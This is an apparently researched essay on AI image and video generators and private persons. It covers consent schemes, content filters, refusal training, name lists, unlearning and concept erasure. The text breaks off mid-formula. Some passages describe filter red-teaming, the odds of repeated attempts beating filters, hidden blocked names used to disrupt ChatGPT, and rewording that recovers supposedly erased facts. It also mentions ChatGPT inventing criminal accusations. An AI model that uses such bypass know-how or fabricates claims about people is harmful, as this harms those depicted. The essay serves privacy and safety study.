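Disability advocates don't all agree. Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse". An internal document had proposed releasing NameTag first to visitors at a conference for blind people, and launching it while critics were busy with other matters. The feature could harm disabled people because, as Aboulafia points out, they are more likely than others to be stalked, and blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows when the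 glasses are recording.

Aboulafia also argues that an accessible tool doesn't have to be intrusive, and a gallery of friends supports that view. The design still needs the friends' agreement, because a user may know people who haven't given permission. A violent man, for example, knows his former wife and has photographs of her. Facebook's old system at least let her opt out, but she couldn't opt out of a gallery he builds on his own phone. A developer can limit the damage by making the device announce only people near the wearer, and by preventing it from searching stored photographs or recording where it recognized someone.

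## Should a model depict a private person?

Most people in ordinary phone photos are private individuals, so a model that refused to depict them would refuse most everyday editing of photos of people, including photos of the user. Michigan Public's *Young professionals are turning to AI to create headshots* (2023) describes Sophia Jones, a new graduate who got her work portraits by giving an AI service a photo of herself. *Parents Are AI-Generating Pictures of Their Kids Instead of Paying for* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that parents upload pictures of their children to ChatGPT to get a cheap substitute for school portraits.

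Families also want pictures of people who have died, and some go much further than repairing a grandparent's portrait. The Star's *Digital footprints* (2025) reports that parents who lost children to fentanyl have been making new photographs and videos of them. In one video, Rachel DeMaio, who died of an overdose in 2016 at 17, appears to tell viewers that she is "speaking to you from heaven". Her family made it to warn people about the drug. Some viewers will find the video disturbing, but her family seems to have as strong a claim as anyone to decide whether it should be made.

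Someone writing a memoir might want a picture of her childhood kitchen with her brother at the table, and a documentary maker might want to reconstruct an accident that nobody filmed. Both have always been free to describe such scenes in words, and film-makers often hire actors to re-enact them. A realistic AI picture is riskier because viewers may take it for a record of what happened, so the documentary maker would have to tell them it is a reconstruction.

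A false face can also protect someone. The 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* digitally replaced the faces of people fleeing anti-gay persecution with those of volunteers. Viewers could still see each person's fear or relief without learning who they were.

Residents may also want satire, such as a picture of the planning committee's chair cutting the ribbon on a flooded housing estate. A model probably wouldn't recognise the chair, so a ban on depicting private people would in practice protect someone who has power over those residents.

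A developer could refuse all requests to depict a private person, accept the user's word that the person agrees, require proof of the person's agreement, or allow depictions by default and refuse certain kinds of content.

### Refusing every real private person

A flat ban on depicting private people stops a pupil from using that one product to make a picture of a classmate, however the pupil words the request, and nobody has to judge whether the picture is cruel.

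OpenAI came close to such a ban with its video generator, Sora. OpenAI told a US senator in a letter that only a small group of users could upload pictures of people at first because the feature might be misused, although artists saw creative value in it. When Sora 2 came out in September 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of real people except users who had agreed to appear, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

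To enforce a ban on depicting private people, a developer has to block realistic faces in general, because a generator usually can't determine whether an uploaded face belongs to a shop assistant, a minor actor or no real person. The developer could exempt faces the system recognises as famous, but that would allow users to put the prime minister in a cartoon while still preventing them from removing a scratch from their parents' wedding photograph.

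In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defends the company's 2025 decision to loosen its image rules. Jang grants that a model is safest if it refuses everything, as a ship is safest in harbour, but says "that’s not what ships or models are for". This is a good argument against banning school portraits. It is weaker for realistic video, which can do more damage and which fewer people need.

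### Taking the user's word

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a set of rules published on 23 March, relaxed Sora's restrictions. Users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after stating that they had the right to upload the pictures and that the people in them had consented. OpenAI did not describe any step in which those people confirmed their consent.

A statement like this makes a thoughtless user pause and gives the company clear grounds to close the account of someone who lied, but it doesn't protect the classmate from a pupil who is willing to lie.

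Requiring consent can also turn away honest people whose requests are harmless. A woman who wants to animate a photograph of her dead mother can't truthfully say that her mother agreed. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent, which, taken literally, rules out repairing a dead grandparent's portrait. The video company Luma AI has a narrower rule. Its *Content Policy* bans realistic likenesses made without consent, which leaves more room for cartoons.

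Besides relying on the statement, OpenAI put tighter limits on videos made from uploaded photographs than on videos of people who had recorded themselves, and still tighter ones on pictures of children and anyone who looked young. It makes sense to allow less where the evidence of consent is weaker. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* points out that OpenAI's post contained no outside evaluation, so it is unclear how well the limits worked.

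### Asking the person depicted

People who recorded their own face and voice for Sora got much more control. OpenAI called the likeness a "character", and its owner chose who else could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see every video that included the character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. An optional stricter setting limited major changes to the owner's appearance and kept the character out of embarrassing situations, so OpenAI didn't have to guess how much teasing each person would accept.

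A day after OpenAI published the March rules, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora, which used a lot of scarce computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the version that developers could build on. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now sends visitors to ChatGPT to create still images. According to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), OpenAI was in talks in October to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it to film-makers, but the two had not agreed terms.

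The closest feature still available is Google's avatar, a digital copy of a user that can appear in AI videos. According to Android Authority, users make one by looking into the camera, moving their head and reading specific numbers aloud. Old footage of someone else is unlikely to contain the right movements and numbers, so the recording is fairly good evidence that the person took part. It can't show that they did so freely, because a controlling partner may have pressured them.

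Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* tells account owners to make the recording themselves and not to let minors do it. Google also restricts each avatar to the account holder's likeness. *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself* contrasts this with Sora, where users could make videos of other users whose settings allowed it.

This check covers only the avatar, so the friends and relatives whose pictures people alter in Google's photo editor don't have to record anything. Verified consent would protect the classmate only if the developer also required it for uploaded photographs. The developer could, for example, send her a link, ask for a short recording and compare it with the face in the picture. The software would compare two faces instead of searching a gallery of strangers, and she could give the explicit consent that European law requires for biometric data.

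Verification creates its own privacy risk, because someone has to keep the recordings. Google stores them in the user's account, deletes them after three years without use, and warns that some jurisdictions may treat them as biometric data. Users can delete them sooner, but videos they have already published stay up. Many people also can't use the feature, because Google limits it to adults with a paid plan and doesn't offer it in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, according to *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*.

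Even a free and universal check would fail people who can't take part, such as a dead grandparent, who can't read out numbers, or a toddler, who can't meaningfully consent. The planning chair could take part but would presumably refuse, so the rule would let every local official veto satire of themselves.

### Refusing by type of content

A developer can instead allow depictions by default and refuse those that are sexual, degrading or deceptive, with stricter limits for children. This allows wedding photographs, memoirs and satire. It also works well against sexual pictures because, as the Grok episode showed, a company can block them without knowing who is in them.

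OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts that testers had written to get around the rules. It ran the prompts through a version of the video model trained only to be helpful, then checked the resulting videos with the filters used in the real product. In the category of sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters stopped 98.4% of the unsafe videos and let through 97.6% of the acceptable ones.

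Those rates are good, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.6% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.984^n

which is about 28% after 20 attempts and 55% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, since a slightly reworded prompt will often fail for the same reason as the last one. A company can also suspend the account long before the fiftieth attempt, so the filters work much better if someone is watching for repeated failures.

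Filters also block harmless requests. At an error rate of 2.4%, they would refuse 24 of every 1,000 acceptable videos. The rate for ordinary birthday videos is probably lower, because the testers were looking for difficult prompts.

Software detects nudity much more easily than cruelty or deceit. OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it. The picture of the classmate sobbing on the canteen floor contains no nudity or violence, and it could just as well be for an anti-bullying poster in which she had agreed to appear. A developer could refuse realistic pictures that show an uploaded person in distress, drunk or committing a crime. That would block the poster and some jokes between friends, but protecting her seems worth it.

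The limits on depicting children could take two forms. GPT-4o's image generator came with a ban on editing children's photographs, which would have stopped the school portraits. For Sora, OpenAI later allowed uploads of these photographs but restricted what users could make from them. The second approach is better for parents, although it depends on filters to detect both a person's age and what is happening in the picture.

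### Grandparents, parents and pictures of children

Content rules do little for someone who doesn't want the picture to exist at all. That complaint divided some families in 2026. The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) describes a framed AI caricature of Ben Metcalfe's family on a grandparent's kitchen wall. Metcalfe, who works in AI governance, had no say in it. A mother received pictures that relatives had made with Grok, showing her toddlers riding the Polar Express, the train from the Christmas story. She had read about Grok's sexual deepfakes and worried about how AI systems might use her children's faces in future.

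These relatives meant no harm. In AARP's *How Using Artificial Intelligence Brought Me Closer to My Grandchildren*, a grandfather who makes AI stories with his grandsons compares the technology to the telephone and video calls, which also helped families stay close.

But a kind purpose isn't consent. Brandon, 22, was uncomfortable with an AI picture his mother had made of him for fun, and pointed out that he had never agreed to it. A rule based on content would presumably allow that picture. It is less clear whose agreement counts for a toddler. Parents normally decide, but a grandmother faced with a consent box may sincerely think that being family is enough.

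Part of the parents' objection is about data. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI trends turns you into an action figure*, advises people to assume that OpenAI uses whatever they type or upload to train ChatGPT in some way. A developer could largely address this concern by deleting uploaded photographs and not training on them.

Brandon's objection would remain, and so would that of a parent in a WIRED report summarised by 凤凰网's *美国祖父母热衷将孙辈写进AI生成童书，引发父母辈大量反感* (2026). This parent had repeatedly told their mother not to put the family's photographs or identifying details into AI tools. The grandmother kept making stories about her time with the child, with characters designed to look like the child and named after relatives. A consent check on uploaded photographs wouldn't reliably catch such characters, because a user can get them from a written description.

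A chatbot can't easily settle these arguments, because it doesn't know what the parents have said, and demanding proof of parenthood would inconvenience everyone making a school portrait. But if the user mentions that the parents have said no, the model should decline. Users have little reason to invent a refusal that counts against their own request, and going ahead would help override the parents' decision.

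Family ties also explain some of this leniency. A user who takes a stranger's picture from a public profile doesn't have the stranger's agreement, or a relationship that would make it easy for the stranger to object. Meta discontinued its image tool Muse Image a week after launch, amid controversy over the tool's remixes of publicly posted pictures.

### Do labels answer the objection?

Developers often respond to complaints about likenesses by labelling what their models generate. Sora's videos carried watermarks and C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin. Google's avatar videos contain SynthID, an invisible mark that software can detect.

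Labels help when someone might believe the picture is real. On a forum of the genealogy site FamilySearch, user JonoT complained that people had added AI-enhanced portraits to the records of JonoT's ancestors as "memories". JonoT sees a photograph as evidence of a real moment and the AI version as fiction. A label that stayed with the file would at least stop a great-grandchild from mistaking the AI version for the original photograph.

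A watermark wouldn't help people who object to a picture that everyone knows is fake. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) promised a visible watermark on every video at launch, but people still objected within weeks. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, described AI videos of real people as "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs" made out of human lives. It also reported that the actress Chaley Rose said she would hate to have her image out there without her permission.

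OpenAI responded to such criticism by pausing videos of Martin Luther King Jr., after users made disrespectful ones, and promising that "individuals" as well as performers would have the right to decide whether anyone could simulate them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Actors have unions and agencies to hold OpenAI to this promise, but the classmate, who has the same complaint, would probably have to start by clicking a report button.

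A label that names the person responsible might be more useful to someone depicted in a video. Many Sora videos had a moving watermark with the creator's name, so the person depicted could see whom to complain about, unless someone had edited the mark out. A pupil might also hesitate to make a cruel video with their name on it.

### A birthday caricature

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and, without telling him, asks for a caricature for a birthday card. Everyone in the office will recognise him and nobody will mistake the drawing for a photograph, but the caricature will exaggerate his features, and he may be sensitive about them.

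A model that refuses to depict any real private person will decline to draw a user's colleague on a card. The user can then type "a tall man with a red beard and tiny glasses" and get a fairly similar card, so the refusal makes the user do some extra work and protects the colleague very little.

Requiring the user to state that the person depicted has consented works badly when the image is meant to surprise a colleague. The user has to either ask the colleague, which spoils the surprise, or tick the box and lie. Most people would probably tick it without thinking of that as lying. The statement helps the colleague only if it makes the user stop and consider whether the colleague would mind.

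If the product required verified consent, the colleague would have to record his face to approve a joke making fun of him. This would fully protect a man who would hate the card, at least from this product, but nobody is likely to go through with it, and the office would buy a card from a shop instead.

Under a rule based on content, the model draws the caricature and has to choose what to exaggerate. It can safely exaggerate his cycling helmet and enormous coffee mug, but not his weight. If the user wants him drawn drunk, the model would do better to suggest another joke, because he may have recently given up alcohol. If the user mentions that he hates pictures of himself, or that the card is for everyone except him, the model should decline.

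He may still dislike the result, but the harm would usually be small and he will know whom to complain to, so allowing the card is the best of these answers. But for a realistic video of him giving a speech in his own voice, the developer should ask him first. People outside the office could take the video for real if someone passed it on, and a colleague who is happy to appear can record his consent.

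## How can refusal be made to depend on who the person is?

A developer can write a refusal rule for a class of people or for a list of individuals. A rule about a class, such as private individuals or children, protects people the developer has never heard of, but the model has to judge who belongs to the class. A list protects only the people on it, and the software only has to find a match, though matching also causes many problems.

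The woman at the crossing has probably never asked an AI company for anything, so only a rule that covers a whole class of people can protect her. A list of names suits someone who already has a problem, such as the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his sons.

### Teaching a rule about a class

The most direct method is to train the model on pairs of examples that differ in one respect. In one pair, the developer attaches the question "who is this?" to a photograph of a president and to one of a shop assistant. The model is trained to name the president, but to briefly decline to name the shop assistant and describe what she is doing. Other pairs keep the material the same and change the purpose. The model should make a spreadsheet of an alumni directory for a user who wants it for a reunion, but not for one who says it is for tracking down an ex-wife.

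A model learns whatever difference most easily separates the examples in each training pair, which may not be the one the developer intended. If every president in the training set stands at a lectern in a suit, the model may learn to name people in suits. The developer therefore also needs photos of politicians on beaches and shop assistants in suits at weddings.

A model has usually never learned the name of a private person, such as a shop assistant, so training it to refuse to name her from a photograph may only teach it to decline when it has no answer. This shortcut is hard to spot, and it won't protect her once the model can search. Some training examples should therefore make a private person's name available to the model, for instance in a search result, with refusal as the correct answer.

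Preference training uses two answers to the same request and a judgement about which is better. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β · log[M(y⁺) / M₀(y⁺)] − β · log[M(y⁻) / M₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. M is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, M₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, β is a scaling factor, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The loss suits matters of degree because a rater can prefer a refusal that describes the woman's red coat to a bare "I can't help with that", and prefer the bare refusal to an answer that names her.

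### Training on a written policy

OpenAI also trains its models on the text of the rule, rather than leaving them to infer it from examples and preferences. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method in detail. Each category of sensitive request, such as privacy, has a written specification of what an answer may contain. A reasoning model receives a request with the specification for its category, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also sees the specification, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

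Models such as o3, from early 2025, learned in this way to decide whether to comply or refuse. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI changed the choice. The model could answer fully, give a partial answer that stayed within the policy, or decline with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI calls this approach safe-completion. A second stage of training then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and multiplies the scores:

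r = h · s

Suppose a user uploads the street photograph and asks who the woman is so they can return a scarf she dropped. An answer that names her might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety (these scores are invented), for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that declines to name her but suggests leaving the scarf at the café behind her might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets a higher reward if it finds a way to help without naming her.

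Refusal training focused on the user's apparent intent, so an innocently worded request could get an answer that a blunter one did not. Safe-completion focuses on what the answer contains. This works better for naming people, because a stranger's name is just as useful to a stalker whatever story the user told to get it. However, scoring the answer still requires information about whether the person is private, which a name alone doesn't provide.

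OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%.

Those reviewers saw only requests about illicit behaviour. OpenAI's automated tests included requests for private data, but more than half of the roughly 9,000 prompts concerned illicit behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports no meaningful difference between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 on personal data in an older, easier test. So the method probably makes refusals about private people more useful, but little public evidence shows that it reduces leaks.

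Partial answers also help less with names than with most subjects, since part of a name either identifies the person or is useless. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that may work better here. It steers refusals towards an explanation and an alternative, without changing which requests the model refuses.

OpenAI's reward depends only on the request and the final answer, so it does not discourage the model from naming the woman in its reasoning. This weakness matters if the product shows users a summary of that reasoning. In the 2026 pilot with Claude Opus 4.6, two of the three names appeared in such summaries.

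### Teaching a list of names

In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to decline questions about particular people but still answer questions about everyone else. They took the names of 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They then tested Llama 3 8B, a small model Meta released that year, and kept the 466 people for whom it answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They put about 47 of those people on the list to protect.

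For each listed person, the researchers replaced the true answers with refusals that contained the name, such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond." They created more examples by swapping names, so a question about the poet Robert Burns's nationality became one about Hammond's, with a refusal as the answer. They did the same for people who weren't on the list, but used the original model's answers, so only the name consistently determined whether the training answer was a refusal.

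The loss in their best version has two parts:

−log M(refusal | question about a listed person) + KL(M₀ ‖ M) on questions about other people

The first part of the training objective makes the refusal more likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises changes to answers about anyone else by measuring how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. The researchers tested each version on questions it had not seen in training.

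| Training method | Correct answers lost about listed people | Correct answers kept about others |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", nothing to protect other answers | 96% | 3% |
| "I don't know", with the KL term | 96% | 52% |
| Preference for "I don't know" over the truth, with the KL term | 22% | 87% |
| Refusal with the name, nothing to protect other answers | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal with the name, with the KL term | 94% | 68% |
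| Refusal with the name, plus ordinary training on other people | 81% | 76% |

Putting the person's name in the refusal clearly helped the model tell people apart, but protecting about 47 people still reduced its correct answers about some 420 others by nearly a third. Its general ability barely declined, with average accuracy on five unrelated tests falling from 62% to 61%. Preference training had little effect on the model's answers about anyone, including the people it was supposed to protect.

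The shorter the list, the more correct answers the model lost about people who weren't on it. When only 1% of the 466 people were listed, the model kept just 28% of its correct answers about the rest. The researchers had used no more examples about unlisted people than about listed people, so a short list gave the model very little practice at answering normally. A company with more computing power could use more examples about unlisted people and would probably get a better result.

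The model had a lot of information about everyone in the experiment, but Staufer's results suggest it would have very little about most private individuals. Refusing to answer questions about them is useful mainly because it stops the model from guessing and, for example, falsely accusing a man of murder.

Anyone who types his name can also infer from the refusal that he is on the list. *FAME* (2025), which tests forgetting on invented actors, warns against leaving such detectable patterns of behaviour. As with faces, the remedy is for the model to reply as it would about any obscure person, for example by saying that it has no reliable information about him.

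### What came after name-aware refusal

In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) suppress a name by changing the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They collect the states produced by prompts that lead to refusals or to "I'm not sure", and find the few directions in which those states mostly vary. They then write artificial prompts containing the protected name and train the model to move the states around the name towards the typical uncertain state. A second term in the loss shrinks any part of the state that still points in other directions. The developer needs the person's name but none of the original training data, so it can hide facts about the person without first extracting them.

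Other methods replace the truth with something false. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes training a model on hundreds of passages that give someone a false birthplace, education and family. Even a few passages that contradicted one another could weaken the forgetting. For a real person, the method is a bad idea even when it works, because the company would be writing the kind of false biography that the privacy group noyb complained about. In an example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), the paper's method, EASE, replaced an invented author's name with "Chien-Ming Lin", which carries a similar risk because someone could easily have that name.

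Suppression can be fragile, as the same example shows. When the researchers reworded the question, models that had gone through four common unlearning methods still gave the author's original name. A developer can also fail to list everything that needs hiding. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), a model still stated a fictional author's sexual orientation after two kinds of unlearning. The paper's proposed remedy starts by asking the model for everything it remembers about the person, so the developer has to compile a dossier on the person before suppressing anything.

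In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave a model one fact about an unnamed person and asked it to choose another fact about the same person from several options. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got 100% of these questions right before unlearning and still got between 58% and 69% right after it, across three standard methods. Models wrote the supposedly forgotten name in their reasoning more than 74% of the time when the person was famous. They never wrote the names of obscure people, but still often chose the right fact.

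The experiment didn't include Liu and colleagues' method, but a refusal that depends on seeing a name presumably has the same weakness. Someone trying to identify a stranger starts with a description and no name, so a name-based refusal mostly stops people who already know whom they are asking about.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that none of this should be called "unlearning". They would reserve that word for removing the influence of specified training data until the model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never had the data, and would call the rest suppression or editing. The distinction matters because someone who asks a company to erase her data, and then gets a templated refusal from the model, may reasonably believe the facts are gone when they may still be in the weights.

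### Filters around the model

Developers can update a filter outside the model the same day they receive a complaint, which is faster than retraining the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a current set of these filters. A language model checks each request against the policy before the image generator receives it. A safety model that reads both text and images then checks everything the user supplied, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. A violation at any of these points stops the request.

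The safety checks also consider the photograph and the instruction together. This matters for the classmate because her school photograph and a request for a picture of someone sobbing on a canteen floor are each harmless alone, and only the combination gives the system a reason to stop.

As OpenAI describes them, these checks concern what happens to the person and don't look up who the person is. A developer could add a list of protected people at the same points. The first check could search the request for their names, and the later ones could compare faces in the uploaded and finished pictures with theirs. Only the check on the finished picture would catch a likeness generated from a written description. The developer of an image generator could also try to erase the listed people from the model's weights.

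A list of blocked names can't distinguish between people who share a name, as the filter that cut off ChatGPT's answers in late 2024 showed. It blocked "David Mayer", a name OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake, and OpenAI soon fixed the error. It also blocked the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim.

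The block stopped the false stories about Hood and Turley, but another man named Brian Hood couldn't have used ChatGPT to polish his CV without removing his name. Users also showed that a picture containing a blocked name in faint lettering could end a conversation, so anyone could have hidden one of the names in a document to disrupt ChatGPT's reading of it.

A filter that searches for a string of letters blocks answers about everyone who shares the name, and training on names doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues found that suppressing answers about one person could also suppress answers about people with similar names, so they trained the model to keep answering about a set of "confusable names". If one David Mayer is protected, that might keep the model answering about David Meyer, but it doesn't help other people named David Mayer. To tell them apart, the system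 needs another detail, such as a town or an employer, which the person asking for protection has to provide. Many questions contain only a name, so the model has to ask which person the user means or answer only about the people with that name who aren't protected.

### The arithmetic of a face list

Faces don't have namesakes, but they do have lookalikes. Suppose a company lets people register their faces and refuses to edit any photograph that matches one. A million people sign up, and the software wrongly matches two different people one time in a million. The formula for a gallery of friends applies here too. An unlisted face matches somebody on the list with probability

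1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The service would wrongly reject 63% of people who had never registered. It would accept a family photograph of five unregistered people less than 1% of the time.

The company can use a stricter cut-off for declaring a match, but most refusals could still be mistakes. If the software makes one false match in 100 million comparisons, a face that isn't on a list of about a million people has about a 1% chance of matching someone on it. Suppose one uploaded face in 1,000 belongs to someone on the list. Among 100,000 faces, 100 are on the list and 99,900 are not, and about 990 of those 99,900 will match by accident. Even if the software caught every listed person, roughly ten refusals in eleven would be mistakes.

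Assuming that the comparisons are independent is also too optimistic, because errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the sister of someone on the list.

False matches are much rarer with a short list. If the list has 1,000 people and the error rate is the original one in a million, an unlisted face has a 0.1% chance of matching someone on it. A company could offer a place on the list to people with a particular reason to fear misuse, such as those with a court order against a stalker. It would fail as a general right for private individuals because too many people would join.

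Even a short list is a biometric database of people who wanted more privacy, so a leak would be serious. If the list stored ArcFace embeddings, a thief wouldn't need the photographs, because a generator such as Arc2Face could turn the embeddings back into faces.

Making a model forget people can also require keeping records of them. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for models that predict traits such as a person's age group from a photograph. Before anyone asks for removal, the system stores an averaged set of features for every person in the training data, including those who may never ask. When someone asks, the operator deletes that person's entry and adjusts the model using one new photograph of them. The researchers treat the stored entries as privacy-sensitive and don't claim that deleting one removes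 everything the model learned.

### Protection inside the photograph

People can also alter a photograph before they post it, making changes that are hard to see but disrupt a model's answers. This doesn't require a list or the company's cooperation.

*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to hide age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. The researchers start with pairs of answers, such as "a person sitting on a park bench" and "a young Asian woman with brown eyes sitting on a park bench", and measure how the model's hidden states differ between them. They do the same for answers that refuse a direct question about a person and answers that comply. Then they adjust the photograph's pixels, changing each colour value by at most 26 out of 255, until the photograph pushes the model's hidden states towards answers that leave out these details or refuse.

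In the main tests, each photograph had one of two alterations. One made the model leave personal details out of general descriptions, and the other made it refuse direct questions. The last three columns show accuracy on ordinary questions about unaltered pictures and pictures with each alteration.

| Model | Personal details removed | Direct questions refused, before and after | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, details removed | Accuracy, questions refused |
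|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60% | 3% → 73% | 62% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69% | 9% → 57% | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| InternVL3 | 86% | 54% → 86% | 61% | 46% | 54% |

Removing details thus reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by between a fifth and a quarter. Someone posting a photograph would probably want both the removal of details and refusals to direct questions, since viewers can ask whatever they like. When Xing and colleagues combined the two, the protection weakened and accuracy fell further. On LLaVA-1.5, the combined version removed 48% of the details, made the model refuse 53% of direct questions, and reduced accuracy by nearly a third, to 44%. The lower accuracy also affects a blind person who asks what is on the table in that photograph.

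These results also come from the models on which the researchers tuned the alterations, but people who post photographs don't know which model a stranger will use. Alterations tuned on LLaVA-1.5 removed 20% of the details on GPT-4o, compared with 13% for random noise of the same strength, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 14%. The advantage over noise was seven percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three on Claude Sonnet 3.7. All three are old models. Saving a protected picture as a high-quality JPEG also reduced refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from 73% to 45%, and heavy compression reduced them to 24%.

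PrivMark doesn't try to hide names. In a side test, a face-recognition network scored the original and protected versions of a face as less similar with PrivMark's alterations (0.50 on average) than with random noise (0.75). The alterations might therefore hinder a face search, but the researchers didn't test one.

*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does try to prevent naming when an attacker fine-tunes a model on photographs that someone has posted. The method alters each photograph to push the model's representation of it towards the opposite of what it would normally be. Training on the altered photographs then teaches the model little that applies to a new, unaltered photograph of the same person. The changes are smaller than PrivMark's, at up to 8 steps out of 255.

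The attacker's model correctly identified people in 94% of tests when no training photographs were protected, and in 2% when all of them were. When four in five were protected, the figure was 51%, rising to 66% when the researchers asked more pointed questions. Few people could protect that large a share, because friends post pictures of them and old pictures are already online. An attacker can also try to remove the protection before training. When all the photographs were protected, blurring them raised the figure from 2% to as much as 32%, and using a diffusion model that removes such alterations raised it to 28%.

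Miao and colleagues didn't measure how much the protection reduces ordinary usefulness. The loss may well be substantial, because the method deliberately distorts how the model processes the whole picture, not only the face. They also generated the alterations separately for each model they tested, so the low figures assume that the person posting knows which model the attacker will use.

Both methods are designed for models that answer questions about pictures, so neither is evidence that a person can be protected against an image generator. Neither method works on a photograph that the pupil took of the classmate, because the classmate never had the file.

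## How is a person erased from an image generator?

A developer can change a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style or someone's face. Researchers call this concept erasure, or identity unlearning when the concept is one person. Developers could instead delete the person's pictures and train the generator again, but doing that for every request would take too much computing time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) notes that retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered pictures for its second version took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

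Most later work builds on two methods from 2023. Both start from a name, which suits celebrities much better than private individuals.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced the earlier method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It requires no photographs, only the name of what the developer wants to erase. A model normally generates an image by exaggerating the difference between its noise predictions with and without the prompt, and ESD trains the model to reverse that difference.

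The developer makes two copies of the generator, freezes one and trains the other. At each training step, the copy in training begins a picture from the name and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without. The developer then adjusts the copy in training so that its own prediction, given the name, moves closer to this target:

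ε_old(z_t, t) − η · [ε_old(z_t, t, c) − ε_old(z_t, t)]

Here z_t is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the text encoder's numerical version of the name, and ε_old is the frozen copy's prediction, which it makes without the name where c is missing. η sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the frozen copy predicts 5 for one number in the picture with the name and 3 without it. The name adds 2, so with η = 1 the target is 3 − 2 = 1. After 1,000 training steps toward targets like this, typing the name steers the generator away from the face it used to draw.

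The target follows from a rule about probabilities. The new model should produce a picture x with a probability proportional to

P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where P_old(c | x) measures how strongly the old model connects the picture with the name. Pictures with a strong connection become rarer relative to the rest. A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the slope of the logarithm of a probability, and taking logarithms turns the division into the subtraction in the target.

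The developer also has to choose which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it acts mainly when the name is in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers and suppresses the concept whatever the prompt contains. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed traces of it from other artists' styles. The researchers therefore recommend ESD-x for a named style and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears unprompted. A named person is more like a named style. Newer papers such as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still compare their methods with ESD.

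### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a formula. In a cross-attention layer, the generator multiplies each word's embedding by two tables of numbers, W_k and W_v. The first result determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the second determines what it adds there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites both tables so that the name to erase gives the same results as a neutral phrase.

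For either table W, the developer wants to minimise

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the set of names to erase and P is the set of names to preserve. Each c is the embedding of a name, and v_i is what the old table gave for the neutral phrase. The first sum penalises any remaining trace of the erased names, and the second penalises changes to the preserved ones. The best table is

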